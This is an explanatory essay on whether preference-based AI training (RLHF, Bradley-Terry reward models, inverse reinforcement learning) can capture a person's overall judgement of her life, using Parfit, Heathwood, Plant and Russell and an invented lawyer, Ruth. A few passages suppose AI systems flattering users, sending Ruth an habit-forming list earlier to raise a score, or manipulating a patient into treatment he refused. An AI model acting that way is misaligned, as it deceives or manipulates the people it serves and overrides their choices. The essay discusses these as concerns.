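# Can preference-based value learning represent a person's overall judgement of their life's worth?

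## What is a judgement of one's whole life, and what does a preference learner learn?

Preference learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research in which engineers use the choices, ratings or comparisons of a person or group to build a numerical model of what they want. A preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another. Companies train chatbots this way to make their replies closer to what users like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes reliance on preferences as the dominant practice in AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act according to human values.

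A whole-life judgement is a person's own evaluation of how good their life is overall, and it need not match how much of what they wanted they got. A man may have the house, the job and the children he hoped for and still think at fifty that his life went wrong somewhere. People who missed most of their goals can also judge their lives to be good. If AI systems are to serve people by relying on their preferences, it matters whether a model built from those preferences can represent such a judgement.

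Ruth, an invented example, is a thirty-four-year-old tax lawyer. Her firm has offered her a partnership, a university has offered her a place to train as a midwife, and she can accept only one. She uses an AI assistant every day, mostly for letters, recipes and summaries of case law, and lately she has also used it to talk over the decision. Sometimes the assistant shows her two replies and she clicks on the one she likes better.

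### How surveys measure the judgement

Psychologists treat the whole-life judgement as one part of subjective well-being, which is how people experience and evaluate their own lives. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly high-income countries, distinguishes three parts in its guidelines for national statistics offices. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life, or of one side of it such as work. Affect is what a person feels, usually at a particular time. Eudaimonia covers the sense that one is living well, that one's activities are worthwhile, and that one is competent and free to direct oneself. Surveys measure the whole-life judgement as life satisfaction, usually with a rating on a numbered scale. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting this measure in nationally representative household surveys.

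*The Satisfaction With Life Scale* (Diener, Emmons and colleagues, 1985) introduced the best-known questionnaire. It has five statements: in most ways my life is close to my ideal; its conditions are excellent; I am satisfied with it; so far I have got the important things I want; and if I could live it over, I would change almost nothing. The respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up the ratings, so totals run from 5 to 35. The UNC Center for AIDS Research's *Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS)* divides the totals into bands, from "extremely dissatisfied" at 9 and below, through "neutral" at exactly 20, to "extremely satisfied" at 31 and above. Ruth might put 6 for the conditions of her life, 6 for the important things, 4 for closeness to her ideal, 4 for satisfaction and 2 for living it over, for a total of 22, which is in the "slightly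 satisfied" band.

None of the statements mentions health, money or marriage. Diener explains in *Satisfaction with Life Scale* that they are left out so that respondents can weigh such areas of life against one another however they choose. The total therefore depends on weights that the researcher never sees. Ruth may have given her work twice the weight of her friendships, or given it no weight at all.

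The other common instrument is a single question developed by the social researcher Hadley Cantril. The World Database of Happiness' *Kilpatrick & Cantril (1960)* records an early use, in face-to-face interviews with 100 American adults. The polling company Gallup now puts the question to people in more than 150 countries. Respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and name the step they stand on now. In a follow-up question, they name the step they expect to reach in about five years. Cantril called the scale "self-anchoring" because each respondent decides what the two ends are. Scientific American's *A Study of Aspirations* (1963) describes its purpose as finding "where each man thinks he stands in his own world".

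Gallup sorts the answers into three groups. People who put themselves at 7 or higher now and expect 8 or higher in five years are "thriving"; those who answer 4 or lower to both questions are "suffering"; everyone else is "struggling". Ruth, who puts herself on step 6, counts as struggling however well she expects midwifery or the partnership to go. This is Gallup's description of her life rather than her own. Gallup chose the labels partly by professional judgement and partly because the groups differ in reported health, worry and sick days.

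*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the ladder with the plainer question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" In the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 22 countries, the same people answered both on 0 to 10 scales. The correlation between their two answers was only 0.56, where 1 would mean that the answers rise and fall exactly together, even though interviewers told people to keep thinking of the ladder when they answered the satisfaction question. In the Gallup World Poll, the correlation was 0.63. Egypt ranked near the top of the 22 countries on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. The same paper found that the links between people's circumstances and their answers were more robust than the country rankings, so the ratings do carry information, but they are only evidence of a person's whole-life judgement.

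A judgement of one's whole life differs from momentary feeling. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* (Pavot, 2018) separates the emotional side of subjective well-being from the reflective side, and researchers measure the two differently. To study feelings, they may ask people at random moments of the day how they feel right then, which removes the distortions of memory. Ladder ratings correlate substantially with income, Gallup notes, whereas daily feelings appear to vary with things like time spent with other people. Ruth can laugh through most of a Tuesday and still put herself on step 6 when she stops to think about her life.

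The judgement also differs from a report that she got some particular thing she wanted. Ruth wants the partnership, and on the first of March anyone with access to the firm's records could check whether she has it without evaluating her life. The five-item scale comes closest to counting satisfied wants in the statement about "the important things", but Ruth still decides which things are important. She gave that statement a 6 and the one about living her life over a 2. These answers are consistent, because she has most of what she set out to get but would pursue different things if she started again. Philosophers disagree about whether her judgement is fundamentally a preference about her whole life, which Derek Parfit calls a global preference, as opposed to a local preference about a particular thing or moment in it.

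### Preferences, stated and revealed

An engineer who wants to know what Ruth prefers can go by what she says or by what she does. Stated preferences are taken from people's words, including their answers when asked to choose between two options. Revealed preferences are inferred from conduct. Ruth says she would rather spend her evenings with her sister, but she stays at the office four evenings in five. Her stated and revealed preferences conflict, and neither is obviously right. She may be deceiving herself about her sister, or she may stay late because she is afraid of her managing partner.

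The idea that conduct reveals preference comes from economics. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, rational choice theory represents a person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and treats the person's choices as attempts to maximize its expected value. Theorems, most famously John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, show that any ranking of outcomes that obeys certain axioms of consistency can be represented by such a function. Much of machine learning adopted both the utility function and the assumption about choices.

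Inverse reinforcement learning is the clearest case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number called a reward to each situation and action, and a program adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the engineer instead starts from a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, assuming that the person was more or less maximising the total. Engineers usually model this approximate maximising with a rule called Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. Applied to Ruth's calendar, such a method would tend to assign a high reward to evenings at the office. Designers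 of recommender systems reason similarly when they assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

### Feedback training in three steps

Behaviour is a poor source of information about what people want when they can recognise a good performance but cannot give one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours, whose movements are hard for people to demonstrate. They used people's comparisons instead. Others had tried this on smaller problems, and they made it work with large neural networks. The technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

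Preference learning begins with collecting comparisons. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some tasks. A contractor could also say that the clips were equally good or that she could not compare them, and the researchers left pairs she could not compare out of the data. Language models also learn from comparisons, but of text, and *HPS* (2025) describes each item as one prompt, two replies and a ranking. Ruth's click supplies one such item.

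Christiano and colleagues used short clips to reduce the human effort each comparison took. Earlier experimenters had asked people to compare whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions over time. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. A life is also a trajectory, but it is far too long for a contractor to watch two and compare them.

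Next the engineers fit a reward model, a model trained on human feedback that gives any option a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length account of current practice, presents the Bradley-Terry model as the canonical basis for this step. On that model each option A has a score r(A), and the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

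P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose reply A has a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. With equal scores it is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance of one beating the other.

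To fit the model, the engineers start with the choices people made and look for the scores under which the formula makes those choices most probable. If people preferred A to B in 73 comparisons out of 100, a gap of about 1 between their scores fits best. If they also preferred B to a third reply, C, 73 times out of 100, then C belongs about 1 below B, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C about 88% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. A neural network extends this method to replies that no one has judged. During fitting, the computer calculates a penalty for each comparison, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With the 73% prediction above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. The computer adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the sum of the penalties.

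In the 2017 version, a clip's score was the sum of the rewards for each moment in it. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor had answered at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is clearly better.

The last step is to train another system to get high scores from the reward model. In the 2017 experiments, the simulated robot or game-player learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output in place of a reward from the designer. All three steps ran at the same time, so new behaviour supplied new clips for people to compare, and their comparisons corrected the reward model. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of judging was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. With a chatbot, the reward model scores the replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

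Nine years later, the core of the method looks much the same. *RENEW* (2026) gives the same formula as the standard one for feedback training, and each pair of segments has a label showing which one is preferred or that they tie. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this too assumes that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

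A preference learner learns a set of scores whose differences predict which of two options people will choose. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, which is why Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined". The procedure makes no reference to a person's life, and whether the scores could still represent one depends on what "represent" means.

### Three senses of "represent"

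Saying that a preference learner can represent a judgement may mean that its format can express the judgement. The format is a number for each option or, as in the 2017 experiments, a number for each moment, added up. Suppose Ruth thinks a life that starts badly and ends well is better than one with the same years in reverse order. The format can express her judgement if some assignment of numbers of the permitted kind ranks the two lives as she does. Whether such an assignment exists is a mathematical question, so more clicks from Ruth would not help to answer it.

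One may instead mean that the data can reveal the judgement. An engineer can tell from Ruth's clicks which of two letters she found better written, but not necessarily whether she thinks her years in tax law were well spent. A format could be able to represent that opinion even if nothing she does with the assistant reveals it. She could tell the assistant which step of the ladder she is on, but the result would then depend on how far such an answer can be trusted. Evidence on this question has to come from psychology and from tests of what models can predict about people.

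One may instead mean that the result deserves to guide what a system does. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin proposes that a set of someone's values is a good target for an AI system only if a life that scored highly on a measure derived from those values would be good for that person. He observes that people value things in many ways, including in their choices, in their considered beliefs and in what they take pleasure in, so a designer has to specify which of these the system is to learn. He would distrust any target that gave a high score to a life of direct brain stimulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise separate the thesis that a utility function describes a person's choices from the thesis that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences. They reject both, but one could accept the first and reject the second.

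Ruth's case shows why the refusal might be reasonable. Suppose she judges that life as a midwife would be the worse life for her because she wrongly believes she would fail the examinations. A model could represent that judgement exactly and predict it from her messages without error, and still be a poor guide to what the assistant should tell her the night before she has to reply to the university.

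## Is a judgement of one's whole life just one more preference?

Parfit (1984) introduced the distinction between local and global preferences in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. He sorts theories of what makes a life go best for the person living it into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils her desires. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for her whether or not she wants them. Desire theories have the most in common with preference learning, since both start from what people want. Desire theories can treat a person's view of her whole life in two very different ways.

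### Summative and global theories

The simplest desire theory counts every desire. Suppose Ruth meets a stranger on a train who seems to have a fatal illness, and she badly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and he later recovers without her knowing. On the simplest theory, his recovery makes Ruth's life better, which Parfit finds implausible. He turns to a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about her own life.

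Whether such desires are fulfilled can still depend on things she never learns. Parfit imagines being an exile who has lost all contact with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, his own life is no worse on the Success Theory, however much he wanted the child to live. If their lives go badly because he brought them up badly, his own life is worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent and failed.

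The Success Theory also needs a rule for combining desires. A summative rule gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, further from zero the stronger the desire, and the total measures how well the life went. A global rule counts only desires about the person's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. It would count Ruth's wish that she had spent her twenties differently, but not a local desire such as her wish to leave the office by six today.

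Summative theories assign numbers to global preferences as they do to all others. Ruth's view of her whole life would then be just one more preference, and enough small satisfactions could outweigh it. On a global theory, only another global preference could outweigh it.

Parfit argues for the global rule with an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. You have ample supplies, so you always satisfy it at once. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you did before.

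Parfit gives no numbers, but some invented ones make the problem plain. Thirty years contain 10,950 mornings, ignoring leap days. Give each satisfied craving +5, and subtract 1 a day for your regret at being addicted:

10,950 × (5 − 1) = +43,800

On a summative theory, whoever injected you did you a great favour. Yet for all thirty years you would prefer never to have been addicted, because you dislike the thought of being addicted to anything and find it a nuisance to carry the drug around. This regret would have to exceed 5 a day to make the total negative, and Parfit supposes that it is far weaker than the craving. Changing the unit would not change the result, since multiplying every number by ten leaves the total positive. On a global theory, the injection made your life worse because you prefer not to be addicted. Parfit does not count the morning cravings separately, since you already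 considered them in forming that preference.

Parfit argues that the summative theory cannot be repaired by ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire. If the theory ignored it, it would imply that great pain could not be bad for anyone.

Parfit believes countless real cases have the same structure. For instance, Ruth's firm circulates a list each morning showing the hours everyone billed the day before. She opens it as soon as she wakes, badly wanting to find her name near the top, and it usually is. She also wishes she had never started caring about it.

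In Parfit's other case, you choose between two lives. One lasts fifty years and is excellent throughout, full of happiness, achievement and love. The other goes on indefinitely and is always barely worth living, with nothing bad in it and a few small pleasures a day. Suppose an excellent day is worth 100 and a drab day 1. Fifty years of excellent days total 1,825,000, and the drab life reaches that total after 5,000 years. After that, a summative theory implies that the drab life is better. Parfit does not believe it would be better, and he thinks he would globally prefer the fifty years.

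### Heathwood's defence of adding up

Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends summative theories against both cases and complains that Parfit's definition of "global" is obscure. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher, and few desires are bigger than that, but it was not about his whole life. Conversely, an injection on a particular morning is a part of your life, and you can consider that part as a whole, so the craving for it would count as global. Engineers who wanted to collect only global preferences would have the same difficulty. Ruth's wish to be a midwife concerns her working life, and Parfit's definition does not make clear whether that wish belongs in the data.

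Heathwood doubts that the drug case is possible. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it, and still wants it as she gets it, yet she is supposed to feel no pleasure. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it, so by his account the injection should be pleasant. But if it is pleasant and does no harm, Heathwood cannot see what is bad about it. The addict is like someone who comes to crave coffee every morning and always has some. Psychologists reserve the word "addiction" for habits that cause distress or harm, and Heathwood suspects that the label distorts people's reaction to the case.

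The addict still wishes she were not addicted. Heathwood compares her to a person whose severe religious upbringing left her with a preference against innocent pleasures that she regularly enjoys. It would be best for her to lose that preference. If she can't, she is better off having the pleasures and leaving her weaker wish to be without them unsatisfied.

This reply is more convincing about the drug than about Ruth's list. Ruth may enjoy seeing her name near the top, but she objects to the list because she thinks it has led her to care about the wrong things. If that is a good reason, her wish to be rid of the habit may deserve to override the daily satisfaction, even if the wish feels mild. The summative calculation weighs desires only by their strength, so it ignores how good the reasons for them are.

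Heathwood's answer to the case of the two lives starts from Parfit's own remark that he would probably prefer the fifty excellent years whichever life he was living. Anyone living the drab life would then constantly wish for the other one, and a summative theory counts that unfulfilled wish too. If the wish contributes −2 a day and the small pleasures contribute +1, every day comes to −1 and the drab life is worse at any length. The case counts against summative theories only if the person in the drab life has no global preferences and takes each day as it comes.

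Heathwood argues that the long life is better even then. His argument first compares the fifty excellent years with a hundred years that are each about 95% as good. Most people would choose the hundred, which contain 1.9 times as much good in total. The next step compares those hundred years with two hundred, each 95% as good as before, and so on. After about 90 steps, each year is less than 1% as good as at the start, but the longer life seemed better at every step. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, so the last life is better than the first.

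A global theorist can insist that he prefers each life to the one before it and still prefers the first to the last, but these preferences are circular. If the theory counts them as they are, Heathwood argues, the drab life is both better and worse than the excellent one. If he must first make them consistent, he will presumably give up his preference for the fifty years. He could instead reject one of the steps, but each is so small that any stopping place looks arbitrary. A few philosophers deny that if each life is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. Heathwood sides with J. M. E. McTaggart, who discussed a similar choice in 1927 and blamed the preference for the short life on people's poor grasp of enormous lengths of time and their bias towards the near future.

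The argument shows that a person's global preferences can conflict with one another, so the global rule will not always give a usable answer. It does not show that adding up is right in general. A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent preferences that form a circle, because numerical scores always rank options in order. If a person compares each neighbouring pair round the circle once, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, even when she had no doubt about her answer.

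### What a preference learner adds up

Engineers choose between Parfit's two rules when they decide what people will compare and how to combine the results. If they added up the reward from each moment of a life, as Christiano and colleagues do for a clip, they would be following a summative theory. A system trained on data from Ruth's phone would assign a high reward to opening the list, because she does it every morning, and a high total score to a life with thousands of such mornings. An assistant trained to raise that score might send her the list earlier.

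Under the global model, a learner would be fitted to comparisons between whole lives or long stretches of them. If Ruth nearly always chose a decade without the list over one with it, the same Bradley-Terry formula would give the decade without it a much higher score. Her mornings would affect that gap only through her own view of how much they matter.

Some proposals in AI research fall between the two. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes identifying a person's partial preferences and combining them into one overall preference. Like the summative approach, this builds the overall preference from many smaller ones. But Armstrong would also include meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Ruth's wish not to care about the list could therefore reduce the weight given to her caring about it. The size of the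 reduction would depend on the designer's rule for combining preferences.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that improve people's well-being, notes that preference learning leaves open which preferences count and over what time horizon to measure them. Measuring only small, immediate preferences is a known danger with chatbots. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of users who prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. A user could make either choice every day and still regret it when asked about the year as a whole.

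### Russell's proposal to learn which life a person would prefer

In chapter 7 of *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines learn people's preferences over whole lives. They would predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer", and treat these predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In the same passage, which Gardels reproduces in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell adds that there could be billions of such models, one for each person on Earth. He speaks of preferences rather than values to avoid implying that he would install his own moral code in the machine.

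Everyday requests are evidence about this larger preference. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gives the example of asking someone to fetch coffee. The person asking would rather have coffee than not, but does not want anyone to kill, empty her bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. Her request is "just a little local manifestation" of an overall preference structure. Because the machine is uncertain about the rest of that structure, it has a reason to ask permission before acting and to let people switch it off.

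In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines people's objectives more technically as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Ruth's choice between becoming a midwife and becoming a partner is a choice between lotteries, because each decision could lead to several different lives, some happy and some not.

Russell wants machines to learn people's preferences among complete futures, which cover more than a judgement of one's own life. A complete future includes the stranger on the train, and Ruth may prefer the future in which he recovers even if she doesn't think her own life goes better in it. A machine that had learned her preferences would still need some way to pick out the ones that concern her own life, a distinction Parfit tried to make with the Success Theory.

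Inferring a global preference from local evidence also takes many steps. Russell observes that people's actions do not always reflect their preferences. A chess player who blunders into defeat did not prefer to lose. He adds that people organise what they do in hierarchies, committing to write an essay, then to write its introduction, then to choose the next word. A machine, he says, probably has to understand these hierarchies to understand what people do. Ruth stays late to finish a memo that she hopes will please a client, and she wants to keep the client so that she can become a partner. Her late evenings alone do not show whether she wants the life that all this leads to.

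Asking Ruth directly is also difficult. The forum post *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* describes Russell's idea as showing a person films of her possible lives from start to finish and asking her to pick one. It objects that nobody could take in all the possibilities, so someone would have to simplify them, and it is unclear where to start. Ruth could compare summaries of two lives, but her choice might depend on what the summaries left out.

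In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) accepts that Russell wants machines to satisfy preferences over complete future lives, but disputes that aim. In Wright's example, a patient declines a treatment because he is afraid of the pain, although he knows it would serve his overall good. A machine designed to satisfy his preferences over lives might conclude that he "really" wants the treatment and manipulate him into having it. Wright, who follows Kant, thinks the machine should respect his refusal first and help him with his fear second. Since the example assumes that the machine has ranked the patient's possible lives correctly, Wright is disputing what that ranking permits the machine to do.

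### Plant's argument that the two theories coincide

If a global preference and a whole-life judgement are the same thing, a system that learned Ruth's global preferences would also have learned her judgement. The philosopher Michael Plant argues for something close to this in a working paper, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*. On a life satisfaction theory, a person's well-being consists in her own judgement of how her life is going overall. Plant argues that this theory is the same as the global desire theory, though philosophers usually treat it as an alternative to Parfit's three kinds of theory.

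He starts from the premise that life satisfaction theories rest on subjectivism, by which he means the view that each person decides what makes her own life go well. He gives the example of a painter who is miserable in his poverty but judges that his life goes better than it would if he became an accountant. A hedonist has to say that the painter would be better off as an accountant, while a subjectivist treats the painter's judgement as decisive.

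The next premise is that the global desire theory is subjectivist too, because what a person wants for her life as a whole is up to her. Other desire theories are not subjectivist in this sense. If only local desires count, the addict in Parfit's case is better off however strongly she denies it. Plant calls the summative theory a hybrid because it counts both her view of her whole life and cravings she considers irrelevant to it.

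He then argues that there can be only one subjectivist theory, because all subjectivists agree that well-being consists in whatever each person decides it consists in, and they agree about why. If he is right, the two theories are the same.

Plant also gives a more direct argument. On one theory, well-being is a person's evaluation of how their life is going overall, and on the other it is the satisfaction of their desires about how it goes overall. He asks how people could evaluate their lives except by comparing how their lives are going with how they want them to go.

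One objection is that satisfaction with life is a state of mind, whereas whether a desire is satisfied depends on the world. If you want there to be cheese on the moon and someone secretly puts it there, you have what you wanted but feel no more satisfied. Plant answers that desire theories and life satisfaction theories each come in a version that depends only on the person's state of mind and a version that also depends on the world. Heathwood has defended a desire theory in which well-being consists in believing that you are getting what you want. L. W. Sumner, a leading defender of life satisfaction theories, holds that a person is not doing well if she is satisfied only because she is misinformed, for instance because she doesn't know her partner is unfaithful.

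Another objection is that judging and wanting are different mental states. Plant replies that a global desire is a mixture of the two. A person works out what she truly wants by examining her urges and judging, "according to some standard", whether acting on them would make her life go better overall.

That reply weakens the direct argument. If Ruth uses a standard to work out what she wants for her life, she can also judge her life by that standard without consulting her wants. She may think that a good life includes some act of courage, and judge that hers has been too timid, although she has never wanted to be brave and does not much want to be now. Plant could say that applying the standard shows she truly wants to meet it. But then "truly wants" means little more than "judges good", and the two theories agree because he has redefined desire as a judgement.

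Plant's own argument against subjectivism also gives a reason to think that judgements need standards. If a person's verdict alone made her life go well, she could make it go as well as possible just by deciding that it was, even if her reason was that two is a prime number. Plant finds this absurd, and thinks it more natural to say that a person judges her life to be going well because it is. To judge that, she needs some prior idea of what a good life contains.

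### Standards, reasons and rankings

Several philosophers hold that evaluating a life involves more than wanting one life more than another. Sumner requires a person's endorsement of her life to be authentic, meaning that it would survive further information and that nobody manipulated her into it. Plant reports that Valerie Tiberius places life satisfaction theories outside Parfit's three kinds of theory and expects a sophisticated version to restrict how people may assess their lives. Plant objects that she never explains how a life satisfaction theory differs from a desire theory. Heathwood mentions other theories, on which the best life for a person is the one that best realises her values, and notes that their defenders insist values are not merely desires.

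Charles Taylor offers an explanation of the difference in his essay *What is human agency?* (1985). In what he calls weak evaluation, a person weighs options by how much she wants them, as when she chooses between two holidays. In strong evaluation, she judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy, brave or cowardly, and she can judge a desire unworthy however strong it is. Ruth's complaint about the list of billed hours is a strong evaluation. In AI research, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes "thick models of value" for AI systems and institutions, cites Taylor's essay.

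A ranking omits such reasons. Suppose Ruth and a colleague both rank midwifery above the partnership. Ruth does so because she thinks her work in tax helps people avoid what they owe, and her colleague because he wants to get away from the managing partner. If the managing partner retires, the colleague may change his mind, but Ruth will not. A learner given only their rankings could not predict this difference. If an assistant offered the retirement as a reason to stay, that would be useful to the colleague but irrelevant to Ruth's objection.

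A defender of preference learning can answer that more rankings would separate them. One could ask each of them to compare midwifery with a partnership under a different manager, or with a partnership spent representing charities. With enough comparisons, a model could predict all of Ruth's rankings, including those that follow from her standards. This is a good answer to the problem of prediction, but it does not cover criticism. If Ruth turns out to be wrong about what her clients do, she has a reason to revise her judgement, and a friend who knows her reason can tell her so. A complete table of her rankings would reflect her mistake but not identify it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the approach that takes preferences to be an adequate representation of human values "preferentist", and the omission of reasons is one ground for doubting that preferences are adequate.

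Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, defines preferences as total comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one option against another, and total because they include everything the person thinks is relevant to the ranking, such as her duties and ideals as well as her likings. On this definition, a preference is the result of applying standards, so preferring differs much less from judging than it first seemed.

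The definition also removes the apparent conflict in the addiction case. Each morning the addict compares an injection with the pain of going without, and everything relevant to that choice favours the injection. When she compares a life with the addiction to a life without it, everything she cares about favours the life without it. Both are total evaluations, but they are consistent because they compare different things. The sum of +43,800 comes from treating her 10,950 morning preferences as if they were parts of a judgement of her whole life.

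Ruth's preference for midwifery, in Hausman's sense, may therefore draw on everything she believes about honesty, money and courage. But a preference learner receives only her ranking of the two lives, and she could rank them the same way whether she thought both would be good or both bad.

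## Can comparisons show how good a life is, or only which life is better?

Ruth's cousin Miriam is also a tax lawyer and has the same two offers. Both women rank midwifery first, the partnership second and their present jobs third. Ruth would be content with any of the three lives, and Miriam with none. Suppose a score measured how good each life would be for the woman living it, with zero between good and bad. Ruth's scores might be 5, 4 and 2, and Miriam's −1, −2 and −4.

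The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices from the differences between scores, and those differences are the same for both women. It therefore gives each of them a 73% chance of choosing midwifery over the partnership and an 88% chance of choosing the partnership over her present job. An engineer who had only their comparisons could not tell which cousin was content.

Collecting more comparisons would not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function partially identifiable when other reward functions would fit the data equally well, even if the data were unlimited. Statisticians usually get a unique answer by adding a constraint, such as a rule that the scores must sum to zero. That rule turns both cousins' scores into about 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Zero then marks the average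 of the available options, and the scores no longer show any difference between the cousins.

Even then, the scores are unique only if the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through a chain, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. If Ruth compares careers only with careers and holidays only with holidays, an engineer can add one constant to the career scores and a different one to the holiday scores without changing the model's predictions for her comparisons.

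### Replies to the same prompt

Language model training has this gap because people compare replies to one prompt at a time. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write the score of a reply y to a prompt x as r(x, y). Adding any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry model's predictions.

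Suppose both cousins ask for help with a letter. Ruth mentions that she has just come back from a fortnight by the sea, and Miriam that she has not slept properly since March. Each woman's circumstances are part of her prompt, so they are the same for both replies she sees. If we added 50 to the score of every reply to Ruth and subtracted 50 from the score of every reply to Miriam, the predicted clicks would not change. Miriam's tiredness can still affect which reply is better for her, perhaps because she would prefer a short one. But we cannot tell from the clicks how well things are going for her regardless of which reply she gets.

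A working reward model produces an overall level for each prompt, since one neural network scores every prompt and reply. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that the classical theory, which deals with a fixed set of competitors, does not carry over directly. But the comparisons contain no evidence about this level, which comes from the network's design and training. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code. A model trained on it will score a poem and a program on the same scale, but nothing in the data supports comparing the two. An engineer who used the average score of Miriam's conversations to measure how good her life is would be making the same mistake.

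### What the size of a gap means

If Ruth picks mushroom pizza over ham nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and the Bradley-Terry model puts the two pizzas ln 9, or about 2.2, apart. If she also picks midwifery over the partnership nine times out of ten when asked on different days, the model puts the careers 2.2 apart as well. The gap measures how consistently she chooses, so it is the same for both choices even though her career will affect the next thirty years and the pizza only one evening.

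Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a starker example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. Because both choices are almost unanimous, the model scores the two improvements as equally large.

The unit of the scores is also uncertain. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a person by the weights she gives to different qualities of a reply and by a "temperature", which is higher the more randomly she chooses. Doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged, so her choices cannot show whether she cares more and chooses more erratically or cares less and chooses more steadily. The paper removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to one, but this convention adds no evidence about how much she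 cares.

A perfectly consistent person would reveal less than one who sometimes makes errors. Skalse and colleagues show that choices without errors give only the order of the options, apart from what can be inferred from how rewards add up over time. Errors reveal the size of the gap between two options because, under the model's assumptions, people make more errors when the options are closer in value, at rates given by an exact formula. Many other patterns of error would not reveal the gaps. Measuring the gaps this way also requires many comparisons of each pair, whereas Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two replies.

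One paper proves that no training method that uses only people's choices between replies can always find the model its developer would most prefer. In its example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a rival improves two other answers by 0.2 each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall. The researchers propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other. They collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs of replies, and a model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a squared error about 56% smaller than that of a model trained on choices alone.

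Nobody actually paid, and people differ in how freely they name sums of money. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for these differences by dividing each person's figures by their standard deviation, but this would also remove any real difference in how much two people care overall. Each amount is the price of moving from one reply to another, so the amounts still don't provide a zero point.

Kaufmann and colleagues use the time people take to answer, since faster answers often indicate stronger preferences. In simulations, their method learned as well as the ordinary one with 61% to 83% as much data. They compare times only within groups of similar questions, such as those answered by one person, because times for very different questions can mislead. Ruth, for example, chooses a pizza in two seconds but has spent months choosing a career.

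Comparisons across domains can correct the scale. Suppose Ruth is offered either midwifery with ham pizza tonight or the partnership with mushroom pizza. If the scores add, the two gaps of 2.2 cancel and the model predicts that she is equally likely to choose either package. She would choose the first every time, and a model fitted to that choice would have to make the career gap larger than the pizza gap.

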